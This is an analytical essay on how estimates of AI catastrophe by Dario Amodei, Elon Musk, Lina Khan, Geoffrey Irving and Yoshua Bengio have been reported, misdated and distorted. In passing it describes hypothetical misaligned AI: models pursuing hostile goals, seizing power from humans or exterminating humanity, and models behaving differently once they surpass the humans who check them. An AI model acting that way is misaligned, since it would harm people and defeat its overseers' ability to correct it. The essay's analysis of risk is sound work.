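Because the 2025 answer was vaguer, news outlets guessed more at its meaning. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described it as the chance of a "society-ending disaster" and gave its own list of what Amodei meant, including existential risks and "badly misused AI". Windows Central called it a 25% chance of AI "dooming us all", in an article whose headline connects the same percentage with job losses. Amodei has separately predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office work, but he didn't attach the 25% to any of his predictions about jobs.

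In the reporters' defence, Amodei was answering a question about "doom" and did not say that he meant something milder. His later writing also shows that he takes the possibility of extinction seriously. But he objected to the term "doom" and used his own words instead, so anyone who summarises his answer as "doom" has to guess how much of the 25% is extinction.

### A range from 2023 with a date from 2025

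Wikipedia's table of p(doom) values lists Amodei's estimate as 10–25% and dates it 17 September 2025. The range is from the podcast, but the date is from the Axios summit, where he said 25%. The page cites the Axios report, which does not give a range for Amodei.

An editor may have changed only the date because the new figure fell within the old range. But the combined entry makes Amodei look as open to 10% in 2025 as he had been two years earlier, so readers cannot tell whether his view had changed. Separate entries of 10–25% for October 2023 and 25% for September 2025 would let them judge.

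Reports had begun misdating the estimate much earlier. A week before the British government's AI summit of November 2023, IBTimes UK said that Amodei had spoken on the podcast "last week", although the episode was by then more than two weeks old. An error of that size hardly matters for an estimate with no deadline, but an error of two years does, because Amodei himself thinks the danger came considerably closer between 2023 and 2026.

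Axios published both versions of the number on 9 September 2026, the day after three Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Axios wrote in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". It wrote in an explainer on how AI could kill us all that he had estimated a "10%-25% chance of a catastrophic outcome".

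Each article reports something Amodei did say. The first gives the year and keeps his wording, but lists him among people who had "echoed" Evan Hubinger's estimate, which was specifically about human extinction. The explainer doesn't date the range, though it warns that people mean different things by "doom". A reader of both could easily conclude that Amodei had changed his mind or that one reporter had made a mistake, but the articles drew on two interviews held almost two years apart.

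### The 2026 essay and what followed

Early in 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay about the dangers of AI. At the start he asks readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, and that they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. This may be why he hates the term p(doom), though Axios did not report his reasons.

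He describes the odds of catastrophe in words, not percentages, when he sets out the problem. "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood," he writes. He believes people can overcome the risks if they act decisively and carefully, and adds, "I would even say our odds are good."

That is compatible with a one-in-four chance of disaster, though it sounds more cheerful. The essay calls the odds good if people act well, while the 25% came with no such condition. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 10% if governments and companies act carefully and 40% if they don't, and that the two cases are equally likely. The overall chance is then (0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 40%), or 25%. "Good" could also describe a 75% chance of success.

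The essay is more useful for showing what Amodei counts as going badly. He imagines that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" suddenly appears: millions of copies of an AI that is more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works far faster than people. He then lists five worries:

- the AI might pursue hostile goals of its own;
- terrorists and others might use it to cause destruction;
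- a dictator or a company might use it to seize power;
- it might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth, even if it is peaceful;
- the speed of change might destabilise the world in ways that are hard to foresee.

He doesn't say that his earlier percentages cover all five, but the first three closely match what he described on the podcast. This supports reading the 2023 range as a total for several kinds of disaster.

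On the first worry, Amodei disputes a stronger form of Hinton's point that power helps with almost any goal. In this form, training on many different tasks inevitably teaches a model to seek power in general, and the model eventually takes power from humans. Amodei replies that people who argue this are treating a vague argument about incentives as proof. He says models are messier than these people assume, because models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from the text they learn from, and don't pursue a single goal with perfect consistency.

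Amodei still takes the danger seriously. He suggests that a model might learn rebellion from science fiction, decide that humans deserve to die for what they do to animals, or believe it is in a video game where it must defeat everyone else. He denies that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but calls it "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening". Nobody has found a way to measure that probability, so by "measurable" he probably means something like "not negligible". Several of his examples end with AI exterminating humanity, which is the best evidence that his 25% includes some chance of extinction.

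The essay also partly fills in the missing time horizon. Amodei thinks powerful AI could be one or two years away and has a very strong chance of arriving within the next few years. If the danger begins when such AI arrives, he must expect much of it to fall within a decade or so. But he allows that progress may be far slower than he imagines, and he gives no date by which a catastrophe would have to happen.

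The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture*, a newsletter summary of his views, reports that he puts the odds of "collapse" at 10 to 25%. It also attributes to him a single quotation which says that nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing, continues "That's right. 25% is too high", and promises to make the probability much lower. But "that's right" sounds like a reply, so the plane comparison may well be the interviewer's. If the summary is accurate and he gave the range after the Axios summit, he had gone back from the single figure he gave there to his 2023 range. The writer could also have taken the range from older coverage. "Collapse" is a different outcome from those in his other estimates, and may also be the newsletter's word rather than his.

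In the autumn of 2026 his public statements became more urgent. On 13 September, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quoted him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks and that "we need to slow down". When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, he promised that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", according to *The making of Anthropic*, a page on the site CEO Interviews. These statements are about what people should do and give no new probability.

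### Whether the number is marketing

Some critics think that when Anthropic's chief executive describes the dangers of AI, he is also marketing the company's products. They argue that a product capable of ending civilisation must be very powerful, so fear of it impresses customers and investors. Axios reported that when Hubinger gave his estimate in September 2026, many people saw it as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", because the company was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

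Semafor quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's "AI czar", as accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company or industry shapes regulation in its own favour, for instance by supporting requirements that smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

Shakeel Hashim makes a different criticism in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. He takes the warnings seriously but says Amodei's proposals don't match them. In his own essay, Amodei expects powerful AI within a year or two, yet he recommends starting with laws that make companies disclose what they are doing and adding stricter rules later. Hashim notes that California took almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass even a disclosure law. He argues that such timid proposals make it easy to dismiss the warnings as "hype and bluster".

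That is also a fair point about the number, since people who believe in a one-in-four chance of disaster usually act on it. But according to The AI Corner, Amodei argues that many others will build the technology regardless. Someone who believes that can sincerely put the risk at 25% and keep building in the hope of lowering it.

Amodei has also defended his motives. In an interview covered by Fortune (2025), he called one claim about them "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". He said that his father had died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% three or four years later, and that this had taught him how urgent the benefits of technology are. He answered the general charge of exaggeration by saying that people assume both the optimists and the doomers are exaggerating, and nobody asks, "Well, what if they're right?" Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) took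 this reply as its theme.

Neither reply shows that 25% is his honest estimate. The story about his father explains why he wants AI to succeed, but someone selling AI would want that too. "What if they're right?" is a good reason to examine the arguments, but it would apply equally whether his estimate were 5% or 50%.

How Amodei came to give these figures counts somewhat in his favour. In July 2023 and September 2025 he was answering an interviewer's question, and the second time he objected to the term before answering. Both times he said a good outcome was much more likely. He doesn't seem to be campaigning on a frightening number, although an executive who talks about danger as often as he does can expect to be asked for one.

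"This is not a marketing stunt," wrote Jacob Coxon, one of the three Anthropic researchers behind the September 2026 warnings, in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private, which would mean that their public statements understate their concern. Coxon had just resigned, so he had less reason than Amodei to promote the company. But he did not name the executives or report any private figures, so his account is no basis for raising Amodei's 25%. The suspicion of marketing doesn't show how much to lower it either.

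## Elon Musk: a borrowed figure and its changing range

Elon Musk runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, left three years later, and later started a rival AI company, xAI. Lists and news reports give his probability of AI catastrophe as 10–20%, 10–30%, 20% or "as high as 20%". The figures he has given himself since March 2024 are all between 10% and 20%. In the statement that lists usually cite, he credited the number to Geoffrey Hinton.

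### The Abundance Summit, March 2024

Musk gave the figure during the "Great AI Debate" at the Abundance Summit, where he said there was "some chance that it will end humanity". As Benzinga (2024) reported in Spanish, he then said he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance was about 10% or 20%. He immediately added that the positive scenario outweighed the negative one. He called a future of abundance the most likely result, because he saw no meaningful limit to what an economy with AI could produce.

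"Outweighs" could mean that the good outcome is more likely, or that it is worth the gamble. Business Insider chose the second reading in a headline that gave the risk as a possible 20% and continued "but we should do it anyway". Musk's comment on the video, posted on X on 28 March, supports the first reading. He wrote that outcomes range "from terrible to great, but the latter is more likely". Someone can think a good outcome is four times as likely as extinction and still think the gamble is not worth taking, so the headline attributes an additional opinion to him.

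Press coverage soon omitted or confused Hinton's part in the figure. Windows Central wrote that Musk had not shared how he came to his conclusion, although he had said he agreed with Hinton. VCPost's *Elon Musk Claims AI Could Destroy Humanity* (2024) reversed the roles and reported that Hinton had agreed with Musk.

That mistake is easy to repeat because Musk spoke three months before METR published the recording in which Hinton gave 10 to 20%, so sorting the two statements by date puts Musk first. Musk must have had an earlier remark of Hinton's in mind, perhaps the 10% that later reports mention. His phrase "or something like that" suggests that he was quoting from memory.

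### Two rows, one judgement

If Musk took his number from Hinton, then in a list that includes both men, Musk's row adds little evidence that the number is right, even though the two rows appear to show similar estimates made independently.

Suppose five people each say 10%. Ann and Eve each worked out their own estimate, while Ben, Cara and Dev took theirs from Ann. The list shows five estimates, but only two are independent. If Ann then finds a mistake and drops to 2%, the three who relied on her should drop too, and the average would fall from 10% to 3.6%. If all five had worked separately, Ann's correction would have lowered it only to 8.4%.

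Averaging the five rows is also worse than averaging Ann and Eve alone. The plain average gives Ann's reasoning a weight of 4/5 and Eve's 1/5. If their errors are independent and typically equal in size, with variance σ², the variance of the list's average is

(4/5)² σ² + (1/5)² σ² = 0.68 σ².

Counting each woman once gives 0.5 σ², and five separate judgements would give 0.2 σ². So the three repetitions make the average less reliable, because they reduce the weight of Eve's judgement.

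Musk had his own reasons to worry about AI, and told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he "always thought" it would be an existential risk. He presumably would not have endorsed Hinton's figure of 10 to 20% if it had struck him as absurd, so his agreement is some evidence that an informed person finds it believable. But he might have found 5% or 30% just as believable if Hinton had said that instead. A fair count would treat the two men's views as somewhat more than one judgement on whether the danger is serious, and as about one on its size.

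In April 2025 Hinton in turn cited Musk, saying he was "in the unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk" that there is a 10 to 20% chance of AI taking over (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). He called this a "wild guess". According to The Daily Beast, he also repeated the range to CNN's Jake Tapper and named Musk as someone else in the tech world who shares his fear.

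These interviews could lead a reader to count Musk as support for Hinton, but it would be circular to also count Hinton as support for Musk on the basis of the Abundance Summit. The phrase "happening to agree" does suggest that Hinton reached his figure separately, and he had given METR the same range ten months earlier without crediting Musk. But he also told METR that the range took account of "everybody I know". If that includes Musk, Hinton may have counted a little of his own opinion as Musk's.

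Musk and Hinton were talking about slightly different events. Musk had spoken of the end of humanity, and Hinton of AI taking control, which people might survive.

### The later statements

On 29 or 30 October 2024, news outlets reported a new version of the figure, which Musk gave at an investment conference in Riyadh. He said AI was "most likely going to be great", with a chance "that could be 10% to 20%, that it goes bad". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, mentions this alongside reports that xAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $40 billion. The range had not changed since March, but "goes bad" covers far more than extinction. Musk also called AI "a significant existential threat" at the event, so he may still have meant extinction.

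In March 2025 Republican Senator Ted Cruz of Texas interviewed Musk at the White House for the podcast *Verdict*. Cruz asked whether Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, was real, and how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* gives his reply as "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent… in five to ten years". Musk then said the glass was 80 to 90% full and put the likelihood of "extreme prosperity for all" at 80%.

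Unlike the earlier answers, this one has a deadline, but a loose one. Musk's wording is consistent with both 20% within five years and 10% within ten. At a constant yearly risk, the first means about 4.4% a year and the second about 1.05%, a more than fourfold difference. His deadlines also warrant some caution. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Musk calls himself "pathologically optimistic" and has brushed off questions about missed targets at Tesla.

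Two written versions of the interview lack the 20%. In The Singju Post's transcript, Musk answers "Likely, maybe 10%" and gives the time frame as "Actually 10 years". Metacast's *Complete Interview-A Sit Down w Elon Musk at the WH* has the same first answer, followed by "Fat ten years", which looks like a software mistranscription of "five, ten years". A compiler who worked from either text would enter 10% within ten years, omitting the 20% and the five-year time frame.

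The fuller version, "20% likely, maybe 10%", is almost certainly right. It is ordinary speech, whereas hardly anyone would call a one-in-ten chance likely, as "Likely, maybe 10%" does. It also fits Musk's next remark, that the glass is 80 to 90% full, which leaves it 10 to 20% empty.

As he had the year before, Musk credited Hinton in June 2025, this time at AI Startup School, an event for young engineers. According to the Chinese transcript *Elon Musk:數位超級智慧、多行星生命、如何發揮作用* (2025), he thought a good outcome was very likely, but supposed he agreed with Hinton that the chance of annihilation was perhaps 10 to 20%. On the bright side, he added, that left an 80 to 90% chance of a great outcome.

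Musk also told the engineers that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and would certainly arrive by the next. For someone that sure, the risk if superintelligence arrives equals the overall risk from it. Hinton had been much less sure that it would arrive soon, so Musk could adopt his number unchanged only if Hinton meant the risk once such AI exists. More likely, neither man meant his number this precisely.

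Musk said at the same event that he had delayed working on AI and humanoid robots because he did not want to make *Terminator* real. He said he then concluded that they would come with or without him, and he preferred to take part. Amodei makes a similar argument. Musk's reasoning doesn't show how he would arrive at a probability of 10 to 20%.

Musk gave no percentage at the launch of the model Grok 4 in July 2025. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that he thought AI would "most likely" be good, and that he wanted to be there to see it even if it wasn't. At X Takeover, another 2025 event, he recalled having said that the future was "80%, maybe 90% likely to be awesome". PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk* records that he then put 10% on a "situation like Terminator".

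| Occasion | Bad outcome | Chance | Good outcome | Deadline | Credits Hinton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance Summit, March 2024 | AI ends humanity | About 10% or 20% | Abundance, "more likely" | None stated | Yes |
| Riyadh, October 2024 | AI "goes bad" | 10–20% | "Most likely going to be great" | None stated | Not in the quoted remarks |
| Cruz interview, March 2025 | Robots annihilate humanity | 20%, "maybe" 10% | "Extreme prosperity for all", 80% | 5–10 years | No |
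| AI Startup School, June 2025 | Annihilation | 10–20% | A great outcome, 80–90% | None stated | Yes |
| X Takeover, 2025 | "Like Terminator" | 10% | "Awesome", 80%, "maybe 90%" | None stated | No |

Like Hinton at AI for Good, Musk gives the same figures whether the outcome is everyone's death or something vaguer. He seems to use a stock phrase meaning "probably fine, but the danger is serious" for whatever disaster is under discussion. The 10% he gave at X Takeover is weak evidence that he had grown calmer, since he still put the chance of a good outcome at 80 to 90%.

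By August 2026, Musk's message about abundance was getting attention of its own. Fortune (2026) wrote that he had repeatedly predicted that robots and AI would make work optional and wages irrelevant. The next month, Cruz brought his risk figure back into discussion.

### How the range becomes 20%, or 30%

On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic became news, Cruz recalled Musk's answer on the American talk show *The View*. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) gives the range in its main headline and in the article, but its second headline gives only a "20% Chance of Killing Us All". The article also dates the podcast to "back in January", which would make the estimate eight months old instead of eighteen and put Musk's deadline of five to ten years most of a year too late.

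Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’* gives the correct month and prints the original answer, but its headline, too, gives only the 20% figure. It also says Musk wanted any killer robots to be American and not Chinese, but in both transcripts it was Cruz who said that.

Headline writers have reason to prefer the top of a range, since one number is shorter than two and the larger one is more alarming. A range often becomes a single number in small steps. Musk said about 10% or 20%. Business Insider's "could be a 20% chance" is defensible, because 20% was one of the values he allowed. Without "could be", the phrase would present the upper limit as his estimate. Windows Central gave 20% in its headline and 10 to 20% in the text of the same article.

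Which outcome a writer describes matters as much. Musk usually gives a range for the good future too, and a writer could take the top of that range and report that he thinks AI is 90% likely to turn out well. That implies a 10% risk, half the figure that alarming headlines take from the same remarks. A headline can include both ends of the range and Musk's own words, "goes bad", as Quiroz-Gutierrez's does.

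In September 2026, Axios gave Hinton's estimate as 10–20% and immediately afterward put Musk's at "as high as 20%". That phrase is accurate as an upper limit, but placing it next to Hinton's range suggests that Musk holds a separate and perhaps gloomier view, when he had twice attributed his range to Hinton.

The 30% is harder to explain. PrivacyTools' *P(doom)*, a copy of Wikipedia's article from about June 2025, lists Musk at "c. 10–30%" and cites the Business Insider article about the Abundance Summit. Musk did not go above 20% there or in any of his statements in the table above. An editor may have been thinking of another remark without citing it, or may have made a mistake. Wikipedia's live table now lists 10–20%, with the same citation.

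The old copy also lists Musk at 10–30% and Hinton at ">50%", Hinton's independent impression. A reader could not tell from these rows that Musk had been agreeing with Hinton, though identical ranges might have suggested a common origin.

The wrong range was still circulating more than a year later. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists Musk at 10–30% in a table of five people. Her entry for Sam Altman differs from the one in the old copy, so she probably used a later version or another list. Shendruk argues that a p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign" and that famous people's reputations, not data, make such numbers persuasive. Musk's entry supports her argument more than she seems to realise, since his estimate was largely Hinton's and nobody may have ever given the 30% figure.

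## Lina Khan and the few figures given by officials

Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law, under President Joe Biden. Lists give her probability of AI catastrophe as 15%, a figure she stated in November 2023 at the end of a podcast interview about other topics. Very few people have put a percentage on AI catastrophe while holding public office, so compilers who want to include a government official have had few options besides Khan.

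### The last question on *Hard Fork*

Khan was known for taking on large companies, especially in technology. When she left office, The National (2025) reported her saying that FTC challenges had led companies to abandon 43 harmful mergers. She approached AI in the same way. According to *FTC Chair Lina Khan Delivers a Warning to Big Tech About A.I* (Crawford, 2023), she told an audience at Stanford on 2 November 2023 that the antitrust laws had no exemption for AI. She also said, "Much is uncertain about what the future of this technology will look like."

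Eight days later, Khan was a guest on *Hard Fork*, a technology podcast hosted by the journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. The episode, The New York Times' *Personalized GPTs Are Here* (2023), was light, with other segments on a chatbot that gave investment advice in the spirit of Roose's late grandfather and a party for owners of Bored Ape cartoons. The published description says that Khan will discuss how her agency regulates AI and whether her tactics against big technology companies are working, but it doesn't mention extinction.

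The interview was mostly about competition law, copyright and open models, which anyone can download and run. The hosts then asked their usual last question, which was how likely AI was to "kill us all". Khan said that she had to stay an optimist and would hedge on the low side. When the hosts asked whether that meant zero, she said, "Maybe like 15%."

This wording comes from an automatic transcript, and speech recognition software can easily confuse "fifteen" with "fifty". Fifteen is much more likely here, because hardly anyone would say they will hedge low and then give 50%. The small words around the number are less certain.

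### What the entry "Lina Khan, 15%" omits

Khan's phrase "hedge low" may mean that she thought the risk was low and wanted to say so cautiously, or that she had a higher figure in mind and lowered it, in which case 15% is less than she really believed. Her remark that she "had to" stay an optimist points slightly towards the second reading, since it sounds like a requirement of the job. Hinton gave a lower figure in public than the one he reached by himself, but he stated both numbers and explained the adjustment. Khan gave only one number, so readers can't tell whether she hedged or by how much.

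The follow-up question, which suggested zero, may also have lowered Khan's answer of 15%. Psychologists call it anchoring when a number in a question pulls the answer towards itself. Had the host asked "So, less than half?", she might have said 30% and felt just as optimistic. One short exchange isn't enough to tell whether anchoring affected her answer.

Roose, who asked Khan the question, put his own figure at 5%, according to A.Team's *What's Your P(doom) Number?*, a company newsletter. If he held that view at the time, the 15% Khan gave as an optimist was three times his estimate. People who have spent years around AI researchers may consider 15% optimistic because some of those researchers say 50% or 90%. Someone hearing a p(doom) for the first time would probably find a 15% chance of everyone's death appalling.

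Khan gave no time horizon, and she did not say whether she was assuming that anyone builds superintelligence. A blank column or a note in a list would tell readers that the time horizon is missing. Lists could also give the date of her estimate, which matters because the estimate is now three years old. Her change of job matters too, but PauseAI's list still gives her former post as though she held it.

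The question was also well outside her agency's work. At the FTC's technology summit in January 2024, an official who introduced Khan described a round table with artists, writers and musicians whose work generative AI was affecting, and a project against fraud with cloned voices (FTC (2024), transcript). Neither task requires a view on whether AI will exterminate humanity. Nothing suggests that her staff had produced an estimate of that risk or that Khan was reporting one, though her title makes her 15% look official.

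She doesn't seem to have repeated or revised the figure since. In July 2026, the economist Krugman (2026) asked her in *Lina Khan on AI and More* where AI policy had been going before the change of administration. She talked about Nvidia and the big cloud companies as possible gatekeepers, firms that change their terms of service to train models on people's emails, and callers who use a cloned voice to convince grandparents that a grandchild needs money. She did not mention extinction in that answer. The question was about the FTC, so the omission is weak evidence about her own fears, but it fits the impression that extinction was never central to her thinking about AI.

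### Why a quick answer can still be sincere

Khan may still have meant it. The host had offered her an easy way to avoid giving a number. She could have agreed that the risk was zero, or laughed and said that existential risk was someone else's responsibility. Instead, she gave a number that might have embarrassed her, in front of a large audience, while running a federal agency. People often answer a direct question honestly when they haven't had time to prepare, and a joking tone makes it easier to admit to a worry.

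Khan's answer is also clearer than most about what counts as doom, because she was asked about AI killing everyone. Amodei's 25% could include disasters that most people survive. Taken literally, Khan's 15% is a probability of extinction, so her probability of existential catastrophe should be at least that high.

This can put two people in the wrong order on a list sorted by percentage. If extinction makes up only a fifth of Amodei's 25%, he puts its probability at 5%, a third of Khan's figure, but the list would still rank him above her.

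Hinton and Musk each gave the same figures for extinction as for vaguer disasters, so Khan's figure may not be a precise estimate of extinction risk either. She may have heard "kill us all" as a colourful way of asking how worried she was.

The policies Khan favoured give a further reason for doubt. She told Krugman that the most important innovations have come from markets where newcomers can get funding and compete, and that open models could bring more competition to AI. Many people who fear extinction want nearly the opposite, because they think that competition makes companies less careful about safety and that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. One might expect someone who gave extinction a 15% chance to mention this tension. But Khan had to enforce the laws Congress had passed, and those laws protect competition. She might also reply that a few unaccountable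 companies can't be trusted with a dangerous technology. Her record suggests that the 15% estimate did little to guide her work, but it doesn't show that she didn't believe it.

Khan's answer is too little evidence of what regulators as a group think, though at least one writer has used it that way. She ran one agency in one country, and regulators who deal with weapons, medicines or nuclear power might think about catastrophic risk quite differently. A single figure also can't show how much regulators disagree. If ten had answered and all said between 10% and 20%, their agreement would be worth reporting, but her 15% is equally compatible with the other nine saying zero.

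### Geoffrey Irving's coin flip

The other prominent estimate from someone with government experience is much higher. It comes from Geoffrey Irving, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. By the time he published his estimate, he had left government for Resolution, a new research organisation.

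In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for Time, Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Unlike Khan, he raised the number himself, and he used it to argue for a pause in AI development. He wrote that he was "not claiming precision" and wanted to draw attention to how many basic questions about AI remain unresolved. Time's one-line summary of the essay gives the 50% without that caveat.

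Irving wrote that what people do during a period of two to ten years will determine the outcome. Everyone could die after that period because of decisions made within it. A compiler who took the period for a deadline and listed "50% within ten years" would be attributing a stronger claim to Irving than he made.

It is also unclear whether Irving's 50% is a conditional probability. Some compilers note that it applies only if someone creates superintelligence. But his sentence in Time has no "if", and it can be read as an overall forecast that already allows for the chance that nobody builds such AI. Suppose he thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody does. If his 50% is conditional, the overall risk is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. If 50% is the overall risk, the probability that superintelligence would kill everyone once built is 50/80, or 62.5%.

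The distinction matters more than usual when the person giving the estimate wants a pause, as Irving does. If governments agreed to a permanent halt tomorrow, the overall risk should fall sharply, while the risk if someone builds superintelligence could stay the same. An overall estimate of 50% would therefore also reflect how likely Irving thinks a pause is.

Since he offers the number as a sign of unresolved debates, it may seem to mean no more than Hinton's "we haven't got a clue, so 50%". But uncertainty about several questions doesn't automatically produce a coin flip. Irving names three things that affect our chances: what AI can do, what it is motivated to do, and how people act. Suppose that everyone dies only if all three go wrong. If each has an even chance, the risk is

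0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

If all three stages must go wrong, reaching 50% requires each to have about a 79% probability of going wrong, given that the earlier ones did. If any one of them were enough to kill everyone, and they were independent, a 50% chance for each would give a total of 87.5%. The first way of combining them is more natural, and it implies that Irving thinks things are fairly likely to go wrong at each stage.

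A podcast interview he gave in 2026 suggests that he does. He expected that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, though he said it might take 10 to 20. He thought the AI companies' plans for making it safe might work, but that all their evidence comes from models that are still weaker than people in important ways. He expects models to behave differently once they surpass the humans who check them.

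Irving illustrated such a shift with a story from his time at DeepMind. Around 2022 his team trained a model to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, and it did fairly well. When the team then taught it to write poetry, it readily produced horrible racist verse. The team could notice the failure and retrain the model, but a bad enough failure in a superintelligence might leave nobody able to correct it. The story supports his worry that good behaviour may not carry over to new situations, but the model was small and old, and Irving acknowledges that better models may generalise better.

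He was a little more hopeful on the third point. He said that an agreement among fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and national leaders, could slow AI development, although none of the company heads wanted to hear the argument for slowing down unilaterally. Khan's competition policy tries to prevent an industry from having so few decision-makers, but Irving sees their small number as one of the better reasons to think a pause is possible.

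### Officials who cite others or answer in words

Paul Christiano, who also appears on the lists, gave his figure in 2023, before he worked for the US government, and Irving gave his after leaving government. Khan is therefore the clearest case of an official who gave her own figure while in office. Musk is a less clear case. He was an adviser to President Donald Trump when he answered Ted Cruz at the White House, but he had already been giving much the same range before he took that post, so his answer is not evidence of the government's view.

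Officials have good reasons not to give a probability. A minister who says 10% will have to explain why the government hasn't banned the technology, and one who says 1% will look foolish if a disaster follows. Even after the Anthropic warnings of September 2026, when p(doom) was, in Harford's words, "suddenly mainstream", politicians mostly used other people's numbers. The radio station Gaydio reported that Darren Jones, a former British minister, cited Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% when he called for a new multinational treaty on AI. Cruz quoted Musk. A politician can use someone else's figure to show that the danger deserves attention without having to defend it as their own.

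Other officials describe the danger without giving a number. In November 2025 the American senator Bernie Sanders compared AI to a meteor coming towards the planet and said he worried about losing control of superintelligence. Sanders was calling for people to pay attention, so it would be a mistake to read the meteor as near-certain doom and list him at 95%.

The A.Team newsletter came close to turning a warning from Matt Clifford, an adviser on AI to the British prime minister, into a probability. Clifford had said that models expected within two years could help create biological weapons or cyberattacks that "could kill many humans – not all humans". The newsletter said that this "lines up" with Roose's 5%. It doesn't, because Clifford was describing what might become possible and did not say how likely it was. He was also talking about weapons and cyberattacks that would not kill everyone,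 whereas the newsletter defined Roose's figure as the chance that AI "turns on us".

Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a "hoax"* (September 2026). He gave no probability, and neither did David Sacks when he earlier accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. "Hoax" is a claim about the people giving the warnings as much as about the risk, so it may not mean 0%. By early November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). He may have come to take the danger more seriously, or he may have had lesser harms than extinction in mind.

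Dismissals like this one rarely come with a percentage, so lists of numbers tend to omit them. An average of the figures from Khan, Irving and Musk would make government look deeply worried about extinction, even though the most powerful official had called the fear a hoax.

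## Bengio, Christiano, Altman, Hassabis and LeCun: numbers made from longer answers

Lists of doom probabilities have one cell per person, even for people who gave a chain of estimates or answered only in words. Wikipedia's table gives 20% for Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, and 50% for Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, though each gave several numbers. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, both appear as ">0%", and LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, appears as "<0.01%". These three entries seem to be translations of things the men said in words.

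### How Bengio reached 20%

In July 2023 Bengio told Australia's ABC News, "I got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic." ABC reported that he based the figure on several inputs. Two of them were a 50% chance of human-level AI within ten years and a better-than-even chance that AI itself, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale.

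Half of 50% is 25%, and because the second input was more than half, the product of the two must be above 25%. Bengio's answer was lower, so something else must have entered the calculation. Rounding could explain a drop from 26% to "around, like, 20", but not a drop from 35%. The likeliest missing input is the chance that such an attack succeeds, since people might stop it or limit the damage. If Bengio's second input was 60%, then

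0.5 × 0.6 × (chance that the attack succeeds) = 0.2,

and the missing chance is two-thirds.

The chance of success would have to be lower still if he also counted other routes to catastrophe, since human-level AI could arrive after the decade ends and people could misuse weaker AI to do great harm. If those routes contributed 5 of his 20 percentage points, the main route would contribute only 15, and the chance of success would fall to a half.

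Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published a month before the ABC interview, treats the risk as a product of uncertain probabilities, which has to be averaged over the values they might take. The result depends on whether the probabilities are related. Suppose each of two inputs were equally likely to be 20% or 80%, for an average of 50%. If the two are unrelated, their product averages 25%. If they are high together and low together, it is the average of 4% and 64%, or 34%. If one is high whenever the other is low, it is 16%. Bengio's two inputs probably rise together, because AI that arrives quickly would leave less time to make it safe. Averaging would then raise the product and widen the gap between his inputs and his answer.

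Bengio's inputs are useful even though they don't quite produce his total. If all of his 20% came from cases where human-level AI arrives within the decade, he was giving catastrophe a 40% chance in those cases. Geoffrey Irving's 50% may be conditional on superintelligence, so the two men could be much closer than their rows make them look. A reader who now thinks human-level AI is 90% likely by 2033, and who accepts the rest of Bengio's reasoning, can update his 20% to 36%. Readers can't update Lina Khan's 15% this way because she gave no inputs.

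The ten years in Bengio's answer apply to the arrival of human-level AI. He gave no timeframe for the catastrophe, so "20% within ten years" would overstate his claim.

Wikipedia's editors put both inputs in a footnote, which is more than most compilers do. If Anyone Builds It reprints the 20% without the inputs, but quotes what Bengio said he had been telling people for weeks: "Please give me arguments, convince me that we shouldn't worry." He makes the same request at the start of his FAQ. He offered the 20% as a provisional figure and hoped someone would talk him out of it, which readers can't learn from a table that lists only the percentage.

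### Christiano's separate figures

Christiano led work at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, while there he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. After people misinterpreted some probabilities he gave on a podcast in April 2023, he published a post, *My views on "doom"*, in which he answered several versions of the question separately.

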